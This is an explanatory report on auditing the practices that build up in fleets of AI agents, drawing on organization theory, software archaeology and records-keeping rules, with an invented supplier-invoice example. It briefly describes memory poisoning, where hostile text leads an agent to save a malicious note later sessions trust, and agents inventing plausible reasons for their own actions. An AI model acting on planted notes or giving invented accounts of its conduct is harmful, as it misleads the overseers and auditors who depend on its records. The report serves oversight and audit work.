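# Can organizations audit the practices that build up inside fleets of AI agents?

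## Where an agent fleet keeps its working knowledge

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. It searches files, runs a program, queries a database or sends a message, then uses the result to choose the next step. A fleet is a group of many agents that work for one organization and share some of their instructions, memory or tools.

People who do routine work keep much of their knowledge of it in their heads, and a manager or an auditor can ask them about it. An agent carries nothing from one session to the next unless an outside store supplies it, so a fleet's knowledge of its work sits mostly in prompts, files, databases, settings and logs. Practices build up in the same places. A practice is a way of doing a task that agents repeat, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If an organization wants to know how its agents work, for instance after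 a serious mistake, it has to piece the answer together from these sources.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents using an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents had produced the first such proof two months earlier. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), that proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, and relied on a researcher's direction and a special coordination platform. The larger fleet worked without either. Its engineers supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, some definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. Each agent worked in its own sandbox,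 an isolated virtual machine without internet access, and all of them used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

The engineers told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, and gave no other guidance on how to organize. Any conventions the agents settled on for splitting up lemmas or recording dead ends arose during the run, and anyone who wants to learn them must read the database, the code repository and the logs. Nobody needs to in this case, because Lean checks every step of the finished proof, but most office work has no such checker.

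### Prompts, instruction files and skills

The system prompt is the text that a model receives at the start of a session, before the user's request. The developers who build or launch the agent write most of it, and software may add more. For example, Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service for agents, inserts a note about each memory store that the customer attaches, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. The prompt lasts as long as the session, but a lasting copy remains in the script or program that launches the agent, so people who can read that code can read the prompt. Recovering the prompt from a certain day requires that day's version of the code, plus whatever the software added.

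An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent loads at the start of a session. Many public software projects now have one. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes four kinds for Claude Code, the company's coding agent: an organization-wide file that administrators install on each machine, a user's personal file, a project file that a team shares, and a private file for one user in one project. Claude Code joins them into one text, so no file overrides another, and if two rules conflict, the model may follow either. People write these files, though Claude Code can draft one from existing code and add lines on request.

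Project files usually sit under version control, which records the author and date of every change. The personal and private files normally do not, so a team's repository may hold only part of what its agents load. An accounts department may have no version control, and so no such history for any file. The files last until someone deletes them. They can also record why someone added an instruction. Claude Code strips certain comments before the model receives the text, so maintainers can explain a rule to one another without lengthening the model's input.

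A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of task. Claude Code loads a skill when a user invokes it or when the model judges it relevant, so a skill's presence in a folder doesn't show that any run used it. Staff write skills, and some agents write their own by saving procedures that worked. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a saved procedure can persist after the conditions in which it worked have changed. The survey found almost no systems that retest a saved procedure before reusing it.

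### Memory stores

A memory store holds notes that agents write as they work and retrieve in later sessions. Products differ a good deal in who can see the notes and what happens to old ones.

Claude Code writes its notes as plain text in a folder on the user's machine. They cover things like build commands, debugging findings and the user's preferences. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, and it opens the other files when it needs them. The notes stay on that machine, so each developer on a project can have a different set.

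On Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, many agents can share a store of up to 2,000 documents, and they can write to it by default. Anthropic warns that hostile text in a web page or a customer's message could lead an agent to save a malicious note that later sessions would trust. The service saves a version for every change, but may delete all except the recent versions after 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log records which agent and session a memory came from.

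GitHub takes another approach in Copilot Memory, a feature of its coding assistant. Copilot stores each fact about a repository with a pointer to the code that supports it, checks the pointer against the current code before using the fact, and deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. Repository owners can also review and delete stored facts. This check works because the repository contains the code that the facts describe. To check a fact about a supplier's billing habits, an organization would have to find some other evidence.

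Over many sessions, stores also gather duplicates, contradictions and stale entries, as Anthropic's *Dreams* acknowledges. The Dreams feature has a model read a store and up to 100 past transcripts, then write a reorganized copy without changing the original. Such reorganization can lose provenance, the record of where an instruction or memory came from and how it later changed. Ding and colleagues conclude that the dominant methods of condensing memory do not preserve the origins of facts. With Dreams, someone who doubts a merged entry can check the old store and the transcripts if the organization has kept them.

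### Tool configurations, traces and weights

A tool configuration sets which tools an agent can call, along with their permissions and descriptions. Administrators and developers write it, and it lasts until they change it. The software enforces the permissions whatever the model does, so a rule that denies pushing code to the main branch blocks the command, whereas a line in CLAUDE.md against it is only guidance. In Claude Code, a project's settings override a user's global ones, and local settings, launch options and organization-managed settings override the project's, so an auditor cannot establish what an agent could do in a particular run by reading one settings file.

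A trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results from one agent run. Software writes it automatically, and only people with access to the machine or the monitoring service can read it. Traces tend to be short-lived. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers' data on its own servers is also 30 days. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, keeps agents' conversations for 30 days by default and for a year at most. Managed Agents, by contrast, keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. Claude Code's routine clean-up does not delete the memory folder, so a note can remain after the only detailed account of the run that produced it is gone.

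The model's weights, the numbers set by training, also shape practice. The engineers in Martin's account gave the 1,000 agents an SQL database partly because Claude could already use one, so no file had to explain how. Nobody can open the weights and read this working knowledge as text. The developer changes the weights by training, and when an organization switches to a new model, its agents may work differently even if every file stays the same.

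### Legible and auditable

A store of working knowledge is legible if a person who did not write it can understand it. It is auditable if an outsider can check it against evidence that the audited party cannot secretly change.

The notes that Claude Code keeps on a user's machine are readable plain text, but they can't be audited because the agent or the user can edit or delete them at any time, and edits leave no mark in the file. Managed Agents keeps a history of changes to its memories, but an organization can redact an old version, for example if it contains a customer's personal data. Redaction removes the content and leaves the entry showing who made the change and when, which the service recorded at the time. An outsider can then confirm that a certain session wrote something on a certain day, but not what it wrote. The organization can also delete the whole store along with its history.

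### Six questions for an audit

An audit of a fleet's practices has to answer six questions about each item it examines.

1. What exists? The auditor needs a full list of the instructions, memories, settings and habits at work, including those outside the official files.
2. Where did it come from? This is the question of provenance.
3. Why is it there? An author and a date do not supply the rationale.
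4. Is it true? A note may have been wrong from the start or may have gone out of date.
5. Does it govern what agents do? Agents can ignore an instruction, or would have acted the same way without it.
6. Is the evidence complete and unaltered? Every other answer depends on this one.

Ding and colleagues classify stored information by six axes: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. Provenance matches the second question. Authority is close to the fifth, but it concerns what permits an item to influence an action, and an expired permission may still influence one. No axis covers the rationale. Of the 435 works they classified, 160 dealt with mutability (whether an item can change or expire) and only 72 with authority.

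They also consider an objection to this whole inquiry, that much of what agents store is disposable and controlling it closely would cost more than it saves. They accept this for short-lived information but reject it where an organization keeps the information and something important, such as paying suppliers, depends on it.

### An invented example: supplier invoices

Suppose a company uses a fleet of agents to check supplier invoices against purchase orders and pay them. The system prompt requires agents to send any invoice above €5,000 to a human approver. The shared memory store contains a note that an agent wrote in March, saying that Norvik Paper leaves out order numbers, so agents should match its invoices by delivery date. The tool configuration lets agents create payments but not change a supplier's bank details. The agents also pay invoices that exceed the order by less than 2 percent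 without a query, a habit that appears only in the traces.

| Question | Prompt rule | Memory entry | Tool permission | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exists? | The launch script contains the text. | A search for the supplier's name finds the note. | The auditor must combine all layers of settings. | An analyst has to compare many traces and think of checking price differences. |
| Where did it come from? | Version control shows an engineer's name and a date. | The version history shows the session, but its transcript may be gone. | An administrator's change log, if there is one. | No author or date. The weights or a deleted note could be the source. |
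| Why is it there? | The engineer's comment is only "update threshold". | The note omits the failed match that led to it. | Probably to prevent fraud, but nobody recorded a reason. | Nobody is known to have chosen it. |
| Is it true? | Company policy may since have lowered the limit to €3,000. | Recent invoices will show whether Norvik still omits the numbers. | A test can show whether agents have another route to the bank details. | There is no statement to check, but a sample can show whether the extra charges were valid. |
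| Does it govern what agents do? | Traces show whether large invoices reach an approver. | Traces show whether agents opened the note, and less clearly whether they relied on it. | Yes, for calls through this tool. | Yes. Traces show how often. |
| Is the evidence complete and unaltered? | Only if nobody can rewrite the script's history and the company logs every launch. | Older versions may have expired. | Only if logs include the options at each launch. | Only for the period for which the company keeps all traces. |

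Even traces that look good can give a misleading answer to the fifth question. Suppose every invoice above €5,000 did reach an approver. The rule may be the cause, or the model may refer large payments to a human anyway because of its training. The company can find out with an ablation (removing one component and measuring what changes) by running the same invoices through a test copy of the fleet without the rule. If the copy still refers all of them, the rule did not cause the referrals, and the company has no reason to expect that changing the figure to €3,000 would lower the limit in practice.

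The habit is the hardest of the four to audit, and it could be expensive. If the company orders €40 million of goods a year, overcharges of just under 2 percent on every order would cost it almost €800,000. An agent asked for the reason would probably give a plausible answer, but nothing would tie that answer to the actual cause. If the company keeps traces for 30 days, it can measure how common the habit was last month but cannot tell whether it began with a change of model, with a note that an agent has since deleted, or on the fleet's first day.

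## What organization theory and software archaeology predict

Long before companies had AI agents, they had habits that nobody remembered choosing. Organization theorists have studied how such habits form and why they last, and programmers have worked out ways to understand old software after its creators have left. Both bodies of research yield predictions that an auditor of an agent fleet could test. The organization research mostly concerns offices, universities and factories, so it is more directly relevant than software studies to work like paying invoices, but its subjects were people rather than AI agents.

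### Routines that outlast their reasons

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of earlier research, describe organizations as learning by turning conclusions about the past into routines. They count forms, rules, procedures, conventions and technologies as routines, along with the beliefs that support them. Staff mostly match a routine to a situation instead of calculating the best choice. Newcomers learn "the lessons, but not the history" through training, imitation or a rule book, so a routine can survive after everyone who was there when it began has left.

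The lesson may also be wrong. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel sure they have learned from experience but have mistaken the cause of the result. This happens easily when nearly everything succeeds, because people then credit whatever they did early on. The note about Norvik Paper in the invoice example could have started this way. If suppliers rarely dispute a payment, almost any matching method an agent tries will seem to work, and the agent may save it.

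A competency trap arises when an organization becomes good at an inferior procedure and so never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Clerks get better at a procedure by practicing it, but an agent's weights don't change as it works. A fleet could therefore fall into the trap only through saved procedures and scripts, which make the familiar method easier to repeat.

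Levitt and March also warn that organizations pooling their experience tend to overestimate how much they have, because some of what each learns from the others originally came from itself. A shared memory store creates the same risk inside one fleet. If 40 agents follow the Norvik note and each saves its own note, an auditor may find 41 entries that all rest on a single invoice.

The theory predicts that most entries in a fleet's files and memory stores will state what to do but not what event prompted them. An auditor can check this by sampling entries. But the theory does not imply that this information must be lost. Levitt and March observe that much experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much, and that information technology lowers the cost. An agent can add a sentence of explanation at almost no cost, so a company that requires one might avoid the problem, provided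 the explanations are true.

### Where organizations keep what they know

*Organizational Memory* (Walsh and Ungson, 1991) lists five places inside an organization that hold its memory: individuals, culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the structure of roles, and the physical workplace. It adds archives outside the organization, such as regulators' files. Critics of this literature have objected that its grand theories rest on little field data, and that an organization is not the single entity the word "memory" suggests. The scheme is still useful as a list of places to search.

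Much of organization theory applies to fleets of AI agents. Skills and instruction files hold procedures. Tool permissions and the division of tasks resemble a structure of roles, and a sandbox with its folders is a kind of workplace. What the theory says about individuals applies least, because a fleet has no colleague who remembers what the files leave out, unless the people who set it up are still around.

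If the scheme holds for fleets, no single store will account for all of their practices. An auditor could test this by listing the actions that recur in traces and searching each store for a matching instruction. If many of the actions have no match in the instruction files, that would support the prediction. Those with no match in any store may come from the weights or from entries that someone has deleted.

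Levitt and March report that organizations find it hard to recall knowledge they have not used for a long time. Some fleets have this weakness by design. Copilot Memory, for example, deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, so a note about closing the accounts at year-end would be gone long before the next December. A fleet with such a store is therefore likely to repeat old mistakes most often in its rarest tasks.

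### Routines as described and as performed

*Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern, roughly what people mean by "how we hire". The performative aspect is what particular people do on particular occasions. Feldman and Pentland adapted the distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour to explain why routines change as well as persist. Scholars have never quite agreed on what "ostensive" covers, and by 2016 Feldman was arguing that the pattern can only be understood from the actions.

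Earlier fieldwork in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) described routines, such as hiring, that kept changing as participants responded to the results of previous rounds, though people still considered each the same routine. A written procedure, like an agent's instruction file, is an artifact, separate from both the pattern and the performance of a routine. *Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) used a failed software rollout to argue that managers who design such artifacts are not also designing what people will do.

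This suggests that a fleet's practices will drift while its files stay the same. Feldman's explanation allows a sharper test, because participants can respond to earlier rounds only if they know how those rounds went. Agents without a memory store start each session without that knowledge. If the model, the tools and the incoming work stay constant, a fleet without memory should drift little, and a fleet with memory should drift more. A company could run both on the same invoices for three months and compare their traces. Equal drift would count against Feldman's explanation.

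Pentland (2016) recalls that field notes from work with Feldman contained only fragments of routines, and that this frustration led to ThreadNet, a program for displaying patterns of action. Auditors with access to complete traces would have better material than Pentland and Feldman had.

### How written rules are born, revised and dropped

The most detailed evidence on how written rules change comes from *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), in which James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou tracked Stanford's rules over a century. According to Dobbin's (2001) review, they coded when the university adopted, revised and revoked each formal administrative and academic rule. Another review, also titled *The Dynamics of Rules* (2003), lists accounting and purchasing among the subjects, so some of this history is close to the invoice example.

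Dobbin describes a theory with three parts. First, problems produce rules, and these problems may come from outside, such as new government demands, or from inside, such as a spurt of growth. Second, rules affect one another, so a change to one can set off changes in related rules. Work on one subject also draws attention away from others, and fewer new rules appear as the total grows. Third, new rules change often, then less often as people learn to use them or get around them.

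Schulz (1998) studied rules at a large US research university and found that it created new ones more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. Schulz argues that an organization with many rules handles more events by routine, so it meets fewer new situations to learn from.

Researchers measure how rules age with event-history analysis. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a rule that has lasted to a given age will change or disappear in the next period. How the hazard changes with age greatly affects how many rules survive. If every rule has a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, about 35 percent survive ten years. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, about 81 percent survive, and nearly all of those will stay for good. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used this approach on agents' instruction files and found that the hazard of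 deletion falls with age.

If instruction files behave like Stanford's rules, additions should also come in bursts after a shock, such as a serious error or a new model, and slow down as the file grows. Version history is enough to test both predictions. The slowdown is less certain because it depends on staff meeting fewer situations that no rule covers. A company that adds a line after every mistake, even when an existing line already forbids it, might see no slowdown.

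The evidence on growth is mixed even for human rules. *Weber and legal rule evolution* traces a single law that expanded mostly through revisions of existing sections. An auditor who counts only new instructions would miss that kind of growth. The law also went through rapid collapses and appears to have ended up smaller and tighter. Dobbin cautions that some of the Stanford findings may reflect their time and place, such as the growing legalism of twentieth-century America. People may leave an old rule alone because they have learned to evade it, so an instruction's age is no evidence that agents follow it.

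### Naur's case against rebuilding a program from its text

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about a program could not be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programmers mainly produce a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that code and documents are by-products. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

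Naur's main example involves two groups of programmers. Group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group A gave them the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity, because they didn't use facilities it already had and the documents discussed at length. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

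According to Naur, programmers who have the theory can do three things that documents cannot do for them: explain how each part of the program relates to the world, say why each part is as it is, and judge how best to fit in a change. All three depend on seeing that one situation resembles another. Naur compares this to recognizing a face, for which nobody can write down the criteria, and argues that it cannot be reduced to rules because rules for applying the rules would need further rules.

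Naur therefore says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, an invoice fleet whose designers have all left is dead even if it pays every bill correctly. Naur calls reviving a program from documents alone "strictly impossible", then softens this by saying that an attempt is costly at best and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He thinks it is usually better to discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

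The compiler story shows that one motivated team missed things that were in its documents, not that every team would. Naur's other case, a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, is also an account of experience rather than an experiment, and the expert fault-finders in it relied on the annotated code as well as their own knowledge, so the text did help. A good test of Naur's argument would be to give agents or new staff complete documents but no access to the original designers, ask them for an extension, and have the designers judge the result without knowing who wrote it. Naur would expect changes that work but fit poorly with the existing design. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, apply the argument to coding agents, which they compare to newcomers at the start of every session. A human newcomer, though, can spend weeks reading the code and talking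 to colleagues.

An auditor needs a theory of the system less often than a programmer does, because records alone can establish that an agent paid an invoice or that an engineer changed a prompt in May. Naur's argument applies when the auditor asks why an instruction is there or tries to predict how the fleet will handle a new kind of case.

The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) calls part of this problem "intent debt", the lack of written goals and reasons that people and agents need to change a system safely. Storey distinguishes it from cognitive debt, the loss of shared understanding among the people responsible. A company could reduce intent debt by having agents write a reason beside every rule. But if no employee reads those reasons, cognitive debt may keep growing. An auditor will then find an explanation for the 2 percent tolerance but nobody who can say whether it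 was sensible.

### The methods of software archaeology

Programmers often have to work with what Naur would call a dead program. *Software Archaeology* (Hunt and Thomas, 2002) discusses how to approach unfamiliar code left by others. The field's methods aim for enough understanding to make a change safely, a more modest goal than recovering the whole theory.

One source is version history, which records who made a change and when, which other lines changed with it, and what the author wrote about it. If an engineer added a rule about duplicate invoices the day after a double payment, the date suggests a reason even if the author's comment doesn't give one. This method doesn't work for anything outside version control.

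Programmers can also recover the design from the code by checking which parts call or import others. An agent fleet has less of this structure because a paragraph of instructions does not fix the order of the steps, so the auditor has to reconstruct the order from traces.

Characterization tests record what a program does, whether or not that is what it should do. The programmer runs the old program on chosen inputs, saves the outputs, and repeats the runs after each change to see whether any output differs. Ordinary programs usually give the same output for the same input, but agents may not, so an auditor has to run each case many times and compare how often each result occurs. Twenty runs without a wrong payment are weak evidence, because a fleet that paid wrongly 13 percent of the time would still produce that record about 6 percent of the time, assuming the runs are independent. It takes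 roughly 300 clean runs to rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

These methods depend on a patient reader being able to work out what a system does, and sometimes a plausible reason for it, without help from its creators. In agent fleets, they should work best on instructions kept under version control and worst on habits that appear only in traces.

### Reflexion models

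*Software Reflexion Models* (2001), by Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan, describes a way to compare what people believe about a program with its actual structure. A slightly extended version of Ghimire and Damian's sample instruction file for a web application can serve as an example.

1. State the expected structure. The team believes that the code answering web requests uses the database code, and that only the database code uses Prisma, a library for reaching the database. It also believes that the request code writes to an audit log.
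2. Assign the files to parts. Everything in the folder `src/server/routes/` counts as request code, and everything in `src/server/db/` as database code.
3. Extract the real structure. A tool reads the import statements in every file and lists which part uses which.
4. Compare the two. Each connection is an agreement, a divergence (present but not expected) or an absence (expected but not present).
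5. Investigate the gaps, correct the model or the code, and repeat.

| Connection | Expected? | Found? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request code uses database code | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Database code uses Prisma | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Request code uses Prisma | No | Yes | Divergence |
| Request code uses audit log | Yes | No | Absence |

The comparison does not show whether the code or the team's picture of it is wrong. If a report bypasses the database code, the programmer may have been in a hurry, or the report may need a query that the database code cannot handle, in which case the team should revise its picture. A missing connection to the log may be a serious failure, or the log may receive its entries by a route the tool does not detect. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checking tools found, on average, 77 percent of the dependencies in test code.

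In one industrial study, developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the model instead of the code. An organization that audits its own fleet could similarly rewrite its instructions to match what the agents already do. The audit report would then show full agreement, and an outsider would need the earlier instructions to notice the change.

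For the invoice fleet, the expected structure would be a sequence in which agents read the invoice, find the order, compare the prices, query any difference, and then pay. Traces supply the real sequence. The result depends heavily on how the auditor sorts the events. If the categories are only "read", "look up" and "pay", a payment with a 1.5 percent overcharge looks the same as a correct one. If the auditor separates exact matches from small differences, the traces show a divergence, because agents go straight from a small difference to payment. The method finds only departures from expectations that someone has thought to state, at the chosen level of detail.

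### How far the comparison with staff holds

An organization can copy agents and run them again with a single fact removed, which gives it a great advantage over auditing employees. Levitt and March complain that ordinary life provides too few events to learn from and poor experiments for separating causes. They mention constructing hypothetical histories, accounts of events that might have happened, as one way to supplement the record. Auditors can produce such a history for a fleet with an ablation, in which agents process the same invoice with and without the Norvik note.

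Asking an agent why it follows a practice gives an auditor limited help. Staff also give unreliable accounts of the past, and Levitt and March note that people overestimate how far events result from someone's intentions. But a clerk can at least try to recall paying an invoice months ago, while a new agent session took no part in the earlier work. Unless someone supplies the old trace, the session can only infer a likely reason from the files, which the auditor could do too. Even the original session may invent its answer, because an agent cannot inspect its own weights. Asking 100 copies doesn't solve this, since they share the same weights and may all invent the same reason. An auditor can still use the answer to guess which instruction to remove in an ablation.

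Such a test requires more than the files. To repeat a decision from March, the company needs the same model and that month's prompt, memory, tool settings and supplier data. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the company can test only a successor model, which didn't make the original decision.

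## What record-keeping and audit rules require organizations to keep

Laws and professional standards require organizations to keep certain information as evidence of what they did, which archivists and lawyers call records. These requirements partly determine whether an organization still has the files and traces behind an old decision. The rules developed around office work, so they apply more directly to a task like paying invoices than most research on coding agents does. Archive laws bind public bodies, while a private company's duties come from tax and accounting law, industry regulators, contracts and court orders.

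### What makes information a record

Information becomes a record because of its role, whatever its format. A supplier's invoice is a record because it shows why a company paid, while a clerk's rough sum on the back of an envelope usually is not. ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, asks for four qualities:

- Authenticity: the record is what it appears to be, and the named author made it at the stated time.
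- Reliability: it gives a full and accurate account of the activity it documents.
- Integrity: it is complete, and nobody has altered it without authority.
- Usability: people can find it, open it and understand it.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* and the State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) use the same four terms for material that AI produces.

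The Norvik Paper note in the invoice example could have all four qualities and still be wrong about Norvik. If the version history shows which session wrote the note and when, the note is good evidence of what the agents had to work from in April. A company should keep even a mistaken note, because the mistake may explain a bad payment. But none of the four qualities requires anyone to record why the note exists or whether agents followed it, so an auditor could have excellent records and still be unable to answer two of the six audit questions.

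### The US National Archives memo

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions, procedures and essential transactions. On 21 August 2026, William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies guidance on how the act applies to AI (*Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, 2026). The guidance covers only that act and sets no policy on AI governance, privacy, security, ethics or disclosure in lawsuits.

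Under the act, a record is recorded information in any format that meets two conditions. The agency made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency has also preserved it, or ought to, as evidence of its organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures, operations or other activities, or because the data in it are informative. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from the National Archives and Records Administration, explains the main terms:

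- "Made" means that the agency, its employees or its contractors created the information in the course of their duties.
- "Received" means that someone accepted or collected it for the agency. Text that merely sits on a vendor's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, does not necessarily count until the agency captures it in its own system and uses it officially.
- "Preserved" means filed or systematically stored. For example, an agency may decide that staff who answer freedom of information requests must save the prompts they used to search for documents, in case it has to describe the search in a legal declaration.
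- "Appropriate for preservation" covers information that the agency needs for legal or business reasons, even if no retention policy mentions it.

Whether AI material is a record then depends on its circumstances. An agency should consider whether it used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, had control over it, or must keep it for some other business or legal reason. NARA gives examples on both sides of the line:

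| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompts saved in an agency system and shared with colleagues or used officially | Questions that an employee asked in early research and never saved to an agency system, shared or used |
| Outputs | Results saved in an agency system and used in official business | Results that nobody acted on |
| Meeting notes | Summaries that staff circulate or treat as the official account | Notes that only jog the user's memory |
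| Audit trails | Logs that the agency captures and uses, for instance in an investigation | Logs kept for an employee's convenience, or never acted on |
| Software | Algorithms, models or code written by or for the agency | Commercial products that the agency has not significantly modified |
| Data | Copies of agency records used for training AI | Data that the government does not own, such as data it must return to a vendor after training |
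| Administration | Documents on buying and running AI platforms | No example |

An audit trail here means a log of a user's queries and results. In one scenario, an employee turns on the log while exploring topics for a white paper, then changes direction and never uses or shares the results. The log is probably not a record. In another, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Storing a log does not by itself make it a record. But when the security department suspects an employee of misuse and captures that person's log to investigate, the log becomes a record because the agency's filing rules require such evidence to go into the case file.

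The classification matters most when someone wants to delete the material. Agencies can discard non-records without approval, but they can dispose of a record only under a schedule that NARA has approved. Two general schedules allow quick disposal. One covers transitory records, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation. The agency can destroy these as soon as it no longer needs them. The other covers intermediary records, which the agency uses to create a later record and can destroy once that record exists.

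For other AI material, the schedule usually depends on the kind of record produced. An email written with AI falls under the schedule for emails, and a final report under the schedule for that kind of report. Existing schedules also cover records of developing, testing and auditing AI tools, and some user logs once an agency has brought them into its own system and used them. They do not yet cover policy documents about AI use or records of training, so an agency needs its own schedule before it can destroy those.

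### Applying the memo to a fleet

NARA lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting a document, transcribing or summarizing a meeting, and revising a document. In all five, a person gives an AI platform a task and gets something back. None resembles an agent that works through a queue of invoices overnight and pays them. The statutory definition is broad enough to cover such agents, but for now each agency has to work out how the rules apply to them. NARA may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

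Suppose a federal agency ran the invoice fleet. The shared system prompt would be the easiest of its materials to classify. Staff wrote it, the agency controls it and has built it into a system, and every payment relies on it, so the prompt and each earlier version are almost certainly records. The transitory schedule is a poor fit, because the prompt sets a limit on payments and the agency may need it to account for its spending. The prompt might count as system documentation, in-house software or a policy on the use of AI, which no general schedule covers. Until the agency settles on a category, it has no clear authority to delete old versions.

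The Norvik note is less clearly a record. An AI agent wrote it, and the memo's definition of "made" mentions only agencies, employees and contractors. If the note sits on a vendor's servers, the agency may also argue that it never "received" the note. But the agents used the note in official business to help decide which bills the government paid, and that should make it a record.

Even so, the agency might class the note as an intermediary record, since it contributed to a payment entry. The memo's short definition, read alone, would let the agency delete the note once the entry existed. The entry would show the amount and the date but not why the agents accepted an invoice with no order number, so an agency that expects to explain its payments should not rely on the short definition alone.

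A stored trace is the hardest case, and NARA leaves the judgment to each agency. The trace resembles the log of employees' AI use, which becomes a record only when someone captures it for a purpose such as an investigation. But it may be the only account of how an agent reached a decision, since an agent, unlike most employees, may not be able to answer questions about it later. The agency could therefore conclude that its duty to document decisions makes the trace of every payment appropriate for preservation from the start.

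An agency that takes the narrower view could easily lose its evidence. Say an agent pays the same invoice twice on 3 March, and the logging software deletes the trace after 30 days, on 2 April. In June, an accountant notices the double payment. An investigator would now capture the trace as a record, but it is gone. Deleting it broke no disposal rule, because on this view it was not yet a record. To avoid this, the agency has to decide in advance which traces it will need and copy them into its own system when the payment goes out.

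### Guidance from other archives and the UK regulator

The National Archives of Australia treats all AI-generated content that agencies create or receive as Commonwealth records, but lets agencies destroy low-value material as a "normal administrative practice". Australian agencies therefore decide how long to keep the content, without first having to decide whether it is a record, as US agencies do. For office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the two approaches lead to similar results. Australian agencies can discard most prompts and minor drafts, and can delete a draft transcript of a routine meeting after they file the approved minutes.

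The Australian advice is much stricter about systems that make decisions with little human oversight. Agencies should document how such a system reaches decisions in general and how it reached particular ones. They may need to save the prompts, source content and other inputs behind a decision, and the need grows with their reliance on the system. If the technology cannot preserve enough evidence, the agency should reconsider whether AI is suitable for the task. According to the advice, AI systems generally lack proper record-keeping functions, so agencies should export what they need, with its metadata, to a system designed for keeping records.

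This comes closer to what an agent fleet needs than anything in the US memo. For a Norvik payment, the agency would save the payment, the invoice, the order, the prompt in force that day and the text of the note. An auditor would then have most of what they need to run an ablation.

In Western Australia, state organizations must document their use of AI from design and testing through to decommissioning. The State Records Office of Western Australia also expects them to list the data that AI should not use and to give a reason for each exclusion, such as privacy or security. In the invoice example, nobody had recorded why agents could not change suppliers' bank details. If the restriction barred agents from using that data at all, the organization would need to give a reason under this guidance. But the guidance does not require a reason for every instruction, so the Norvik note could still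 lack an explanation. The office also requires human oversight of disposal when organizations use AI in records management. Letting an agent delete old notes from its memory store on its own would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The New Zealand Government discusses four scenarios: meeting summaries, a chatbot for public enquiries, a pilot project and a document drafted with AI. An agency that drafts a document with AI may need to keep the prompt if readers could not otherwise understand how the text was produced. An agency that runs a chatbot may need to keep a representative sample of conversations, the source material, records of staff oversight, and any advice that amounts to official communication.

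Sampling saves storage and limits the personal data an agency holds, but it works much better for finding common habits than for finding rare ones or investigating a single case. Suppose a fleet processes 10,000 invoices a month and its owner keeps a random 1 percent of the traces. Those 100 traces would probably include examples of a habit that appears in one invoice out of ten. If a habit appears in only one out of 500, there is about an 82 percent chance that the sample includes no examples of it. And if a supplier disputes a payment, there is a 99 percent chance that the trace for that payment was not kept.

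Public authorities in the UK also have to disclose information on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, announced new advice in May 2026 in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026). Most of the advice is about requests that members of the public write with AI, but the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* also covers authorities' own use of AI. If staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the output come under the Freedom of Information Act. If the tool stores past conversations, the authority must search them whenever a request covers them. It should also move official information from the tool to a corporate system with set retention periods.

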